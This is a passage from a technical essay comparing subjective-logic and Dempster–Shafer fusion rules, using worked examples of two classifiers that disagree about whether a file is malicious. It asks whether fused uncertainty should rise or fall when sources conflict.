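and for V sources, u = V/(1/u1 + … + 1/uV). The labels that the sources back do not appear in this formula. For the file, u = 2/(5 + 10) = 0.133 whether source 2 supports x or opposes it. Two sources with u = 0.10 always fuse to u = 0.10, even if they completely contradict each other.

A harmonic mean cannot fall below its smallest input, so averaging never gives an uncertainty lower than both sources'. But the mean stays close to the smallest input and can never exceed V times that value, so a single source that is wrong and extremely confident makes the average confident too. For example, if source 2 had an uncertainty of 0.001 instead of 0.10, the fused opinion would be (0.004, 0.994, 0.002).

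Averaging also needs all the opinions at once. If two opinions are averaged and the result is then averaged with a third, the last source gets half the weight. Bezirganyan and colleagues illustrate this with evidence of 3, 5 and 10 units for one label, which gives 7 in that order and 5.25 in reverse. When sources conflict, the order can change the label. Suppose two sources share source 1's opinion and a third has source 2's, which is wrong. Pairwise averaging gives (0.267, 0.600, 0.133) if the wrong source comes last, but (0.480, 0.360, 0.160) if it comes first. Averaging all three at once gives (0.400, 0.450, 0.150).

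Weighted fusion also averages the evidence, but it weights each source by its confidence, 1 − u:

r = (r1·(1−u1) + r2·(1−u2)) / ((1−u1) + (1−u2)),

with the same formula for s. The weights for the file are 0.80 and 0.90, so r = 6.4/1.7 = 3.76 and s = 16.2/1.7 = 9.53. The fused opinion is (0.246, 0.623, 0.131).

A vacuous opinion gets no weight, which suits a panel of medical specialists where some have no view on the case. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe each expert as choosing their own confidence, and thus their own weight in the decision. This weighting gives a worse result when a source is confidently wrong. The source's confidence counts in both the amount of evidence and the weight, so the fused opinion has less belief in x than plain averaging gives.

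Cumulative, averaging and weighted fusion all discard non-dogmatic sources if any source is dogmatic (u = 0), because they treat a dogmatic source as having infinite evidence, which makes any finite evidence negligible. If source 2 had u = 0, its opinion alone would therefore determine the result.

### Moving conflict to uncertainty

Consensus and compromise fusion keeps the belief that the sources share and turns contradictory belief into uncertainty. Van der Heijden and colleagues define it as a three-phase process for any number of sources.

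1. The consensus phase takes the smallest belief that any source has in each label. For the file this is min(0.80, 0) = 0 for x and min(0, 0.90) = 0 for not-x, so there is no consensus, and each source keeps all its belief as a remainder.
2. The compromise phase multiplies each source's remainder by the other's uncertainty. This gives 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 for x and 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 for not-x. It also multiplies the remainders by each other, and the product of the contradictory remainders, 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, goes to the set "x or not-x". The product of the uncertainties is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.
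3. The normalisation phase rescales the compromise masses so that everything sums to 1. Here they already do. Mass on "x or not-x" says nothing about which label is true, so the rule adds it to the uncertainty, which becomes 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74.

The fused opinion is (0.08, 0.18, 0.74), with a projected probability of 0.45. The four products are the same as in Dempster's rule, but the 0.72 that Dempster's rule deletes becomes uncertainty, as in Yager's rule. If source 2 had supported x, the consensus would have been 0.80 and the fused opinion (0.98, 0, 0.02), so the fused u shows whether the sources contradict each other or agree.

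This protection can disappear when there are more than two sources. The compromise phase multiplies one remainder from every source, and a vacuous source has none. Adding a vacuous third source to the file therefore makes the conflict product zero. Only 0.08 and 0.18 are left in the compromise, and normalisation multiplies them by 3.77. The result is (0.302, 0.678, 0.020), so a source with no opinion has reduced the uncertainty from 0.74 to 0.02. An analyst could remove vacuous sources first, but a weak third opinion such as (0, 0.05, 0.95) has a similar effect, giving a fused u of 0.14.

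### Maximising uncertainty at a fixed probability

Epistemic cumulative fusion starts with ordinary cumulative fusion and then converts as much belief as possible into uncertainty without changing P. For two labels, the highest possible uncertainty is

u = min(P/a, (1−P)/(1−a)),

which is 2·min(P, 1−P) when a = 0.5. Cumulative fusion gives the file P = 9/28 = 0.321, so u = 0.643. No belief in x is left, and the opinion is (0, 0.357, 0.643).

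Subjective logic distinguishes aleatory opinions, which concern a repeatable random process, from epistemic opinions, which concern a single fact. In *Opinion Update in a Subjective Logic Model for Social Networks*, Alvim, Knight and Oliveira (2024) use the bias of a coin as an example of the first and "Beatriz killed Evandro" as an example of the second. Evidence on both sides is informative about the coin's bias, because a coin can land heads on half of its tosses. But Beatriz either killed Evandro or did not, so contrary evidence should cancel out. An opinion about the file is also epistemic. Jøsang makes the same argument using confident witnesses who contradict each other about whether Oswald shot Kennedy. Cumulative fusion would give a confident opinion even though the testimony is inconclusive, so he suggests maximising the uncertainty afterwards.

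The fused opinion, including the high value of 0.643, depends only on P and not on whether the sources conflict. A single source with 1.1 units of evidence against x also has the opinion (0, 0.357, 0.643), although nothing contradicts it. Similarly, the opinion is (0, 0, 1) whether there are four units of evidence on each side, 99 on each side or none. The rule therefore cannot distinguish ignorance, which calls for more data, from conflict, which calls for finding out which source is faulty.

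With more than two labels, the rule can miss conflict almost entirely. The maximum u is then the smallest ratio of P to base rate among the labels, so u stays low if every source gives any one label a low probability. Zadeh's doctors both give the tumour 0.01, and its base rate is 1/3, so u cannot exceed 0.03. In Jøsang's calculation, the doctors' fused opinion is 0.485 for concussion, 0.485 for meningitis and 0.030 for uncertainty.

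Van der Heijden and colleagues warn that analysts should maximise uncertainty only after fusing all the opinions. If we maximise it for the file straight away, the original 26 units of evidence shrink to 1.1. If another source then arrives with source 1's opinion, its 8 units for x raise P to 0.81. Fusing all three opinions first gives 16 units for x and 18 against, so P is 0.472 and x is no longer the favoured label.

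### The rules side by side

The last column below shows what the fused uncertainty would be if source 2 had supported x with the same confidence, with the opinion (0.90, 0, 0.10).

| Rule | b | d | u | P | u if the sources agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.071 | 0.321 | 0.020 |
| Cumulative | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.071 | 0.321 | 0.071 |
| Averaging | 0.267 | 0.600 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
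| Weighted | 0.246 | 0.623 | 0.131 | 0.312 | 0.131 |
| Consensus and compromise | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.740 | 0.450 | 0.020 |
| Epistemic cumulative | 0 | 0.357 | 0.643 | 0.321 | 0.071 |

For cumulative, averaging and weighted fusion, u is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from u alone that the sources contradict each other. The last two rules clearly indicate the conflict, at least for two sources and two labels.

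The file is an extreme case because each source puts all its belief on one label. Van der Heijden and colleagues compare the rules on three milder opinions: A1 = (0.10, 0.30, 0.60), A2 = (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) and A3 = (0.70, 0.10, 0.20). A1 leans against x and the others lean towards it. The last column, which is not in their table, shows the uncertainty after swapping A1's belief and disbelief so that all three lean towards x.

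| Rule | b | d | u | P | u with A1 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0.651 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.721 | 0.140 |
| Epistemic cumulative | 0.442 | 0 | 0.558 | 0.721 | 0.465 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.738 | 0.184 | 0.078 | 0.777 | 0.066 |
| Averaging | 0.509 | 0.164 | 0.327 | 0.673 | 0.327 |
| Weighted | 0.562 | 0.146 | 0.292 | 0.708 | 0.292 |
| Consensus and compromise | 0.629 | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.723 | 0.048 |

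Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence to get 9.3 units for x and 3 against, which leaves less uncertainty than even A3 had. The epistemic version keeps the same P and quadruples u, but most of that increase would also occur if the sources agreed.

Dempster's rule gives the highest P and the lowest u. It differs from cumulative fusion here because the sources share some belief, and multiplying that shared belief strengthens the majority label.

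The averaged u of 0.327 is the harmonic mean of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. Weighted fusion moves the result towards A3, the most confident source, and lowers u to 0.292.

Consensus and compromise fusion responds most strongly to A1's dissent, with a u of 0.189 instead of 0.048, but this is slightly lower than A3's uncertainty. After the consensus phase, A1 has 0.20 left on not-x, A2 has 0.30 on x and 0.10 on not-x, and A3 has 0.60 on x. The products that combine all three remainders total only 0.048. Normalisation raises this to 0.141, and the product of the uncertainties adds another 0.048. Even the rule designed for conflict can therefore produce less uncertainty than any of the sources has when the conflict is mild.

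### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding evidence is valid only if each piece is counted once. Suppose one source is right, with the opinion (0.70, 0, 0.30), and another is wrong, with (0, 0.60, 0.40). They have 4.67 and 3 units of evidence, so cumulative fusion favours the right label. If a third source copies the wrong one, the evidence against x doubles to 6 units and fusion favours the wrong label. Uncertainty also falls, from 0.207 to 0.158, although the copy adds no new observations.

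| Rule | Wrong source counted once | Wrong source counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | (0.483, 0.310, 0.207) | (0.368, 0.474, 0.158) |
| Averaging | (0.400, 0.257, 0.343) | (0.280, 0.360, 0.360) |
| Weighted | (0.426, 0.235, 0.339) | (0.306, 0.338, 0.356) |
| Cautious | (0.483, 0.310, 0.207) | (0.483, 0.310, 0.207) |

Under averaging and weighted fusion, the rules that Jøsang recommends for dependent sources, the copy no longer lowers the uncertainty, but it still counts toward the result, so both rules favor the wrong label. An analyst who knows which sources are copies can restore (0.483, 0.310, 0.207) by averaging those first and then adding the correct source's evidence. This fix isn't available when the dependence is unknown.

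The cautious rule handles copies without anyone having to identify them. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, proposed it for sources whose evidence may overlap in ways that nobody can describe, such as experts who share some of their experience. The rule represents each opinion by weights, where a lower weight means stronger support. For two labels, the weights are

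w(x) = u/(b+u) and w(not-x) = u/(d+u).

Dempster's rule multiplies the sources' weights for each label, so every additional source strengthens the support. The cautious rule takes the smallest weight instead. With w for x and v for not-x, the normalised version of the rule then gives

b = (1−w)·v/(w+v−w·v), d = w·(1−v)/(w+v−w·v), u = w·v/(w+v−w·v).

In the copying example, the right source has w = 0.3 and the wrong source has v = 0.4. The copy also has v = 0.4, so the smaller of the two v values is still 0.4 and the copy has no effect.

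But the cautious rule also treats independent support in this way. Two independent witnesses with the opinion (0.5, 0, 0.5) fuse to (0.5, 0, 0.5), whereas cumulative fusion gives (0.667, 0, 0.333). Denœux tested this trade-off in a simulation with two classes and ten numerical features, nine of which were equally correlated with each other. For each of 5,000 test cases per class, a classifier formed an opinion from each feature and fused the ten opinions. Dempster's rule without its rescaling step separated the classes better than the cautious rule when the features were independent, but the cautious rule did better at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. The experiment measured true and false positives, so it supports the cautious rule for choosing labels but does not show whether the rule's uncertainties are right.

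The cautious rule does not avoid the problem either. For the file, the smallest weights are 0.2 for x and 0.1 for not-x, and the result is again (0.286, 0.643, 0.071). Denœux recommends the rule only when all the sources are reliable, but two sources that contradict each other about a file cannot both be reliable. If we assume only that at least one is reliable, he recommends disjunctive rules, which give belief to a label only if every source supports it. With distinct evidence, such a rule fuses the two opinions on the file into (0, 0, 1).

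Double counting also occurs when sources repeatedly exchange opinions. Alvim and colleagues simulated two people who do this, each giving the other's opinion half weight and then applying cumulative fusion. Both start with (0.6, 0, 0.4), a projected probability of 0.8. Neither learns anything new, but each exchange adds old evidence again, so both probabilities converge to 1. If the two start on opposite sides, the opinion of the one who passes on more evidence prevails, and if they start far enough apart, both become certain. Averaging and weighted fusion have the opposite problem because the discount removes evidence at every step. Both probabilities then converge to 0.5, even if the two people agreed from the start.

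### Choosing a rule by the situation

Jøsang argues that no single rule suits every case. He compares the dispute over Dempster's rule to people rejecting swim vests because they protect badly in a car crash. An analyst should first understand the situation and then choose a rule by answering four questions:

1. Should it be possible to fuse totally conflicting opinions? If not, use Dempster's rule.
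2. Should fusing two equal opinions return the same opinion? If not, use cumulative fusion.
3. Should a vacuous opinion affect the result? If so, use averaging fusion.
4. Should the rule average conflicting belief, or turn it into a compromise? For an average, use weighted fusion. For a compromise, use weighted fusion followed by vagueness maximisation.

Vagueness maximisation moves belief from single labels to a set that contains them, without changing the projected probabilities. For Zadeh's doctors, it gives 0.99 to "concussion or meningitis" and 0.01 to the tumour, which is a sensible summary of their disagreement. Jøsang prefers this method to consensus and compromise fusion because it is simpler to define for many sources.

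The advice does not solve the problem with the file. If the two classifiers read independent data, they resemble Jøsang's biometric sensors, and the second question leads the analyst to cumulative fusion, which gives u = 0.071. The analyst then never reaches the fourth question, the only one that covers how to handle conflict. If the classifiers are dependent, averaging or weighted fusion gives u of about 0.13. Vagueness maximisation has no effect on a yes-or-no question, because the only set with both labels is "x or not-x", and Jøsang rules out moving belief there since it would become uncertainty. Even for the doctors, u stays at zero, so the conflict shows only in the mass on sets of diagnoses.

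Uncertainty maximisation is an optional step in Jøsang's scheme, and it would give the file a u of 0.643. He also discusses two distant base stations that detect the same phone at the same moment. He says this case needs further investigation, because the inconsistent signals may come from a system error, and suggests revising trust in the sources. This seems to suit the file better than any of the four answers, but it requires someone to check for conflict before fusing.

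Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, question the theory itself. They point out that b, d and u sum to 1, so any two of them determine the third. An opinion is therefore equivalent to the interval from b to b + u, which Dempster–Shafer theory already provides. They also show that reducing several labels to a yes-or-no opinion can change a label's probability. In their example with labels A, B and C, the full set of masses gives A a probability of 0.30, but the opinion on "A or not A" is (0.10, 0.40, 0.50), which projects to 0.267 with a base rate of 1/3. To remove the difference, Jøsang had proposed adjusting the base rate and later adjusting the masses, but Dezert and colleagues see no solid argument for adjusting the masses. They also find defects in the fusion rule and in the link between opinions and Beta distributions.

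Van der Heijden and colleagues reply that the main issue was uncertainty about which of several proposed mappings between opinions and evidence was valid, and that Jøsang's 2016 book resolves it by providing a clear one. They still recommend taking the criticisms seriously.

A clear mapping makes the calculations consistent. The prior weight W cancels out of the cumulative and averaging formulas, so its value does not affect the fused opinion. But adding evidence also requires the opinions to represent comparable kinds of evidence, and the mapping cannot ensure this when an opinion comes from a witness's reliability or a network's learned output.

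## Is it ever right for uncertainty to fall when sources disagree?

Uncertainty mass, u, measures how little evidence there is, and two sources that contradict each other still supply more evidence than one. By this reasoning, cumulative fusion correctly lowers u to 0.071 in the malicious file example. Critics reply that a file has only one true label, so the contradiction shows that at least one source is wrong. Which argument applies depends on what the sources are classifying and whether they might be faulty.

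### A coin's bias and a file's label

Jøsang and colleagues, who separated vacuity from dissonance, point out that if evidence never expires, vacuity can only decrease over time. This can be reasonable even when sources disagree. Suppose two people watch different tosses of the same bent coin. One sees 4 heads and 4 tails and estimates the probability of heads at 0.50. The other sees 4 heads and 14 tails and estimates it at 0.25. Written as (belief in heads, belief in tails, uncertainty), their opinions are (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). Cumulative fusion adds the tosses to get 8 heads and 18 tails, so the fused opinion is (0.286, 0.643, 0.071).

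The fused opinion is the same as for the file, but here its low uncertainty is justified. The standard deviation of the Beta distribution falls to 0.087, from 0.151 for the first observer and 0.094 for the second. The observers disagree only because small samples vary, and 26 tosses give a better estimate of the bias than 8 or 18.

The file example has the same 26 units of evidence in total, but one source holds all 8 units for x and the other holds all 18 against it. If these were coin tosses, one observer would have seen eight heads in a row and the other eighteen tails in a row. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, this record is 246,675 times more probable with two different coins than with one. For the milder split above, the ratio is only 1.15. Cumulative fusion keeps only the totals, so it loses this sign that the coins may differ. Even for a coin, then, the fall in u is justified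 only if both observers watched the same coin and reported it accurately.

Unlike a coin, a file also has no bias to estimate, so a mixture of evidence for and against doesn't describe any property of the file. Guo and colleagues class discord as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and the uncertainty about the file fits that description. For the coin, much of the mixture comes from chance and would remain even if we knew the bias exactly.

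It is not always obvious which kind of question the sources are answering. Daniel imagines three people working out the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910. One has a forecast of clouds and several storms, another has a postcard whose sender was caught in the rain, and the third has a newspaper photograph with sharp shadows that indicate sunshine. Daniel uses the example to show that independent beliefs can have similar or very different values. It also shows that conflicting sources can all be right, because it may have rained at one hour and been sunny at another, and the conflict would disappear if the question specified a time.

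Falling uncertainty is also defensible only if u measures just the amount of evidence. Jøsang and colleagues attribute vacuity more broadly to "insufficient or unreliable information", and give sensor malfunction as an example. If a contradiction reveals a malfunction, their description suggests that vacuity should rise, but cumulative fusion lowers it.

### The colour-blind observer

Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, give the best-known version of the objection. Two observers watch someone draw black, white, red and green balls from a box. Observer A sees colours normally, but observer B has trouble telling red from green. When a red ball comes out, A usually reports red and B may report green. A listener who doesn't know that B is colour-blind considers them equally reliable. Xu and colleagues say that earlier fusion methods would wrongly reduce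 the uncertainty, and that we should "not automatically reduce" it when opinions may conflict.

The example supports this conclusion because a listener with no reason to prefer A to B can't be surer of the colour after hearing B say "green" than after hearing A's report alone.

But Xu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that adding an unreliable or conflicting view "should increase the uncertainty". This assumes that B's report makes the listener doubt A. That doubt would be reasonable if the listener had thought colour-blindness possible but unlikely, and took the disagreement as a sign of it. The example includes this possibility but gives no probability for it, so we can't use it to work out how far uncertainty should rise.

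The claim that uncertainty should be higher is also ambiguous, because it could mean higher than under total agreement or higher than in the original opinions. Bezirganyan and colleagues argue that a decision based on conflicting opinions should be less reliable than one based on total agreement. Dempster's rule already satisfies this requirement, so their argument doesn't show that u should exceed its value in the original opinions.

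Xu and colleagues propose averaging fusion, which implements neither version of the objection because its u doesn't depend on whether the sources agree. Under their Proposition 2, adding an opinion lowers u if the new opinion is less uncertain than the original and raises u if it is more uncertain, regardless of whether the two conflict. Xu and colleagues also distinguish noisy views, which should have high uncertainty, from mismatched views, such as a text about sauce attached to pictures of a burger. Mismatched views can conflict strongly while each has low uncertainty, and averaging does not raise u in response to that conflict.

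Jøsang had earlier used a colour-blind observer to illustrate averaging fusion, but for a different reason. His observers watch the same balls at the same time, so adding their opinions would count the same evidence twice, even if both had normal sight. Jøsang uses cumulative fusion in another example, where the observer realises that he can't tell red from green in poor light and reports "red or green".

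The result depends heavily on what the colour-blind observer reports. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that an opinion limited to single colours must give red and green equal evidence, which wrongly implies that they are equally frequent. Putting the belief on the set "red or green" is better. Suppose A gives 0.80 to red and 0.20 to "don't know", while B, the colour-blind observer, gives 0.90 to "red or green" and 0.10 to "don't know". These opinions do not conflict, and Dempster's rule gives 0.80 to red, 0.18 to "red or green" and 0.02 to "don't know". Uncertainty mass rightly falls, because B has helped to exclude black and white.

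If the only possible answers are red and green, B should give a vacuous opinion. The conflict arises because B doesn't know this and names a colour. A similar fault in a file classifier would make it give a confident opinion that carries no information about the file.

### How a contradiction reveals a broken source

We can calculate how much a contradiction should change our minds if we put a probability on such faults. Suppose each source has a probability of 0.1 of being broken. The calculation needs four assumptions:

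- The base rate is 0.5, and each source breaks independently of the other source and of the true label.
- A sound source is calibrated, so 90% of the files to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are malicious.
- For a given true label, the reports of two sound sources are independent.
- A broken source's reports have no connection with the label, but overall it gives each probability as often as a sound source does, so we can't recognise the fault from one report.

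Take the near-dogmatic pair (0.99, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0.999, 0.001), for which Dempster's rule strongly favours not-x. Their projected probabilities are P1 = 0.995 and P2 = 0.0005. Relative to its overall frequency, a sound source gives the report P 2P times as often when x is true and 2(1−P) times as often when x is false. Averaging over the two labels, two sound sources produce this pair of reports

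G = 2·[P1·P2 + (1−P1)·(1−P2)] = 0.011

times as often as two unrelated sources would. If at least one source is broken, the reports are unrelated and the factor is 1. We multiply the initial probability of each case by its factor and rescale so that the four cases sum to 1.

| Case | Probability before the reports | Probability after the reports | P(x) in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 0.81 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
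| Only source 1 sound | 0.09 | 0.452 | 0.995 |
| Only source 2 sound | 0.09 | 0.452 | 0.0005 |
| Both broken | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.5 |

The contradiction lowers the probability that both sources are sound from 0.81 to 0.045. Weighting the last column by these new probabilities gives P(x) = 0.48, which is almost even, whereas Dempster's rule gives a much more confident 0.09.

For two sources that back opposite labels and do not split their belief, G equals 1 − C, where C is the conflict mass. The probability that both are sound is then

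0.81·(1−C) / (0.81·(1−C) + 0.19).

The conflict mass therefore measures how strongly the reports suggest a fault. For the file, C is 0.72, so the probability that both sources are sound falls only to 0.54, and P(x) rises from 0.32 to 0.39. The effect is smaller because these sources were less certain.

The result also depends on the assumed probability of a fault.

| Probability that each source is broken | Near-dogmatic pair: both sound | Near-dogmatic pair: P(x) | File: both sound | File: P(x) |
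|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

For the near-dogmatic pair, a fault rate of just 1% raises P(x) from 0.09 to 0.35. Two sources with near-certain opinions would disagree so rarely if both were working properly that even a rare fault becomes the best explanation when they do.

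Once faults are possible, the result depends on which source breaks more often, and hardly on the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, which decides it under Dempster's rule. If source 1 breaks 1% of the time and source 2 breaks 10% of the time, P(x) for the near-dogmatic pair is 0.84, so the result now favors the less confident source.

This is consistent with Dempster's rule, which already treats u as the probability that a source is unreliable. The two calculations differ in whether the stated u covers every way the source can fail. If source 2's u of 0.001 covers them all, the extra fault probability is zero and 0.09 is the right answer. An evidential classifier can hardly be expected to meet that condition, because training on clean images teaches a network nothing about how often its camera will fail. Daniel says we need to ask what caused a conflict as well as state its degree. When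 sources are only partly reliable and their reliability is known, he recommends a method that Rolf Haenni and Stephan Hartmann published in 2006.

The assumption that broken sources look normal may not hold. If a fault tends to produce very confident reports, such reports are suspicious even before another source contradicts them. A source that deliberately reports the opposite of the truth would also need a different model, because its reports do carry information about the label.

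### Other measures of uncertainty

So far "uncertainty" has meant both the uncertainty mass u and how close P(x) is to 0.5. These can move in opposite directions, and other measures exist.

- **Dissonance** is 2·min(b, d) for two labels. It is highest when belief is evenly split. Jøsang and colleagues introduced it for opinions such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), where u is zero but the evidence does not favour either label.
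- **Entropy** measures how hard it is to predict the label from P alone. It is −P·log₂P − (1−P)·log₂(1−P), which ranges from 0 bits when P is 0 or 1 to 1 bit when P is 0.5.
- **Beta variance** measures the width of the Beta distribution. With a base rate of 0.5 and W = 2, it is u·P·(1−P)/(2+u).

The table shows these measures for the file under cumulative fusion. The last column again shows the result if source 2 had supported x with the same confidence.

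| Measure | Source 1 | Source 2 | Fused | Fused if the sources agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty mass u | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Dissonance | 0 | 0 | 0.571 | 0 |
| Entropy of P (bits) | 0.469 | 0.286 | 0.906 | 0.222 |
| Beta variance | 0.0082 | 0.0023 | 0.0075 | 0.0012 |

Only u doesn't reflect the conflict. Dissonance rises from zero to 0.571, and entropy to about twice source 1's value. The fused opinion therefore has less uncertainty mass than either source, but its label is less predictable. A system that sends files to a human when u is high would not send this one, but a system that does so when entropy is high probably would.

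The variance is about six times as high as it would be if the sources agreed, but it lies between the two sources' variances. It also shrinks as evidence accumulates, even if the conflict remains. Multiplying both sources' evidence by 100 gives 800 units for x and 1,800 against it. The variance falls to 0.00008, while dissonance is 0.615 and entropy 0.891 bits. The low variance is right for a coin, whose bias we would now know very accurately, but the same evidence does not settle whether a file is malicious.

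The variance is small because the Beta distribution models the label as the outcome of a random process. The total variance of a yes-or-no label is P·(1−P), which is 0.218 for the fused opinion. Only 0.0075 of this is doubt about the underlying probability. The other 97% counts as chance, like the doubt about the next toss of a coin with a known bias. But whether this file is malicious is not a matter of chance, so all of the doubt comes from our lack of knowledge.

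Entropy and dissonance also can't reliably show whether sources contradict each other. A vacuous opinion has an entropy of 1 bit, so high entropy can mean either conflict or ignorance. Dissonance distinguishes the two because it is zero for a vacuous opinion. But it depends only on the fused belief and disbelief, so it is also 0.571 for the two coin observers, who disagreed only because of sampling variation. To detect a contradiction, we have to compare the sources' opinions before fusing them.

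Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust* (2010), study how much one party should trust another, such as a buyer judging an online seller from good and bad experiences. They propose a single measure of certainty, defined from the distribution of the probability of a good outcome. They prove that certainty rises as conflict falls when the amount of evidence is fixed, and rises with the amount of evidence when the level of conflict is fixed. So 8 units of evidence for and 18 against give less certainty than 26 units on one side, whereas u is the same for both.

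These properties do not determine whether certainty should rise or fall when we fuse the opinions on the file, because fusion increases both the evidence and the conflict. The measure also suits sellers better than files. Wang and Singh assume that each party's behaviour is fairly stable, but even a good seller has some dissatisfied customers, so mixed experiences are normal and help to estimate the seller's quality.

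### Averaging probabilities or multiplying odds

The same disagreement exists for sources that report ordinary probabilities and have no u. There are two common ways to pool such reports.

Linear pooling averages the probabilities. For the file this gives (0.90 + 0.05)/2 = 0.475, with an entropy of 0.998 bits. The average entropy of the two reports is only 0.378 bits. The pooled entropy can never be lower than this average, because the entropy curve bends downwards, so a straight line between two points on the curve never rises above it. The difference, 0.620 bits here, is a measure of disagreement called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it is zero only if the reports are identical. The pooled entropy can still be lower than that of the less certain source. For example, averaging 0.5 and 0.99 gives 0.745, with an entropy of 0.82 bits, whereas a report of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit.

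Multiplicative pooling multiplies the sources' odds. Source 1's odds for x are 0.90/0.10 = 9, and source 2's are 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. Multiplying them gives odds of 9/19, or a probability of 0.321. Dempster's rule gives the same P, as it always does when the base rate is 0.5 and the sources share no belief. With any other base rate, we also have to divide the product by the prior odds, because each report already includes them.

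Multiplying the odds also takes conflict into account. When two sources lean in opposite directions, their odds partly cancel, so the result is less certain than the more certain source. For the near-dogmatic pair, multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.091, with an entropy of 0.438 bits, compared with 0.006 bits for the more certain source. Linear pooling gives a probability of 0.498, with an entropy of almost 1 bit.

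The broken-source model shows when each method is right. If both sources are sound and their errors are independent, multiplying the odds is simply Bayes' rule. If exactly one source is sound and either is equally likely to be the sound one, the right answer is the average of their probabilities. If both are broken, only the base rate is left. For the file, these three situations have probabilities of 0.544, 0.432 and 0.024 after the reports, so

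P(x) = 0.544 × 0.321 + 0.432 × 0.475 + 0.024 × 0.5 = 0.39.

Neither method works everywhere, because the weights have to change with the reports. Linear pooling is as cautious when sources agree as when they conflict. Suppose source 1 still gives x a probability of 0.9, but source 2 gives it 0.95 instead of 0.05. The average is 0.925, which is lower than source 2's own report even though a second independent source has confirmed it. Multiplying the odds gives 0.994.

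### When should u itself rise?

The broken-source model clearly supports higher entropy under conflict, but not always a higher u. As when we treated the sources as witnesses, u is the probability that neither source has any information about the file. The probability that source 1 has no information, because it is either broken or sound but uninformed, is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28. For source 2, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19.

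If the sources fail independently, the probability that both lack information is 0.28 × 0.19 = 0.053 before we compare their reports. The contradiction rules out the case where both are informed, which had a probability of 0.72 × 0.81 = 0.583. Dividing 0.053 by the remaining 0.417 gives u = 0.128. This is higher than the 0.071 we get by ignoring faults, but still lower than either source's own uncertainty (0.28 and 0.19). Discounting both opinions by 0.9 before applying Dempster's rule gives the same numbers. In this case, the contradiction probably means that one source is right and the other is wrong, but we don't know which.

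The result changes if the sources can fail together, for example because both depend on the same corrupted copy of the file. Suppose this happens with probability 0.1 and both reports are then unrelated to the label and to each other. The contradiction raises the probability of the shared fault from 0.10 to 0.284. Adding the cases where both sources are sound but neither can determine the label gives a u of 0.335, which is higher than the sources' individual values of 0.28 and 0.19.

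| What we assume about the file's sources | P(x) | Entropy (bits) | Fused u |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated u covers every fault | 0.321 | 0.906 | 0.071 |
| Each source has a separate 10% risk of an extra fault | 0.392 | 0.966 | 0.128 |
| Both sources share a 10% risk of an extra fault | 0.372 | 0.952 | 0.335 |

A fall in u is therefore correct for accurate observers of the same coin. If we read u only as the probability that no source is informed, a fall is also correct for a file when the stated uncertainties cover every fault or any further faults are independent. A rise in u above both sources' values requires an additional condition, such as a shared fault. The label's entropy rises above both sources' values in all three rows, so a low u is no reason to trust the fused label.

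## What should a well-behaved fused uncertainty do?

Whether the uncertainty mass u should rise or fall when sources conflict depends on how the sources fail, so no formula gives the right u for every pair of opinions. We can still test a fusion rule against general requirements, for example that a source with no evidence should not affect the result. Some of the requirements below come from axioms that researchers have proposed for fusion rules or for measures of conflict, and others are new.

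### Axioms for fusion and for conflict

*The basic principles of uncertain information fusion* (Dubois, Liu and colleagues, 2016) proposes principles that should hold whether the sources report sets of possible answers, logical statements, belief functions or ranges of probabilities. *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework for Imperfect Information* (2022) lists eight of them. Under unanimity, fusion accepts what every source considers possible and rejects what every source considers impossible. Fairness means that every source contributes to the result, and commutativity means that swapping sources does not change it. Optimism means treating consistent sources as reliable unless specific information suggests otherwise. Minimal commitment means choosing the least informative result that is otherwise acceptable.

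These principles leave the size of u largely open. If both sources have some uncertainty, neither rules out a label, so unanimity doesn't determine whether the malicious file should get a u of 0.071 or 0.74. An older rule by Dubois and Prade satisfies all eight. It assigns the product of two conflicting sets' masses to their union, which gives the file a u of 0.74. But if we fuse source 2 with an exact copy of itself, the same rule lowers u from 0.10 to 0.01, so the eight principles don't prevent double counting.

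The axioms for conflict come from Destercke and Burger (2013), in *Toward an axiomatic definition of conflict between belief functions*. Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah (2019), in *Several shades of conflict*, restate them as five properties for independent sources:

- Conflict is 0 only when the sources do not conflict, and 1 only when they conflict totally.
- It is the same in both directions.
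- It does not increase when an opinion becomes less precise.
- A vacuous source adds no conflict ("ignorance is bliss").
- Dividing the labels into finer ones does not change it.

The conflict mass C has all five properties, but the degree of conflict from subjective logic does not. The degree of conflict is 0.063 for (0.90, 0, 0.10) and (0.20, 0, 0.80), which do not conflict under the first property. Changing the second opinion to the more precise (0.90, 0, 0.10) lowers the degree to 0, which breaks the third property.

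C has a different weakness: it can be positive for two identical opinions. Martin considers this a problem in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, and his axioms require identical opinions to have no conflict. Destercke and Burger's axioms don't require this, so C suits theirs but not his. This choice affects how two of the fusion rules score below.

### Eight requirements

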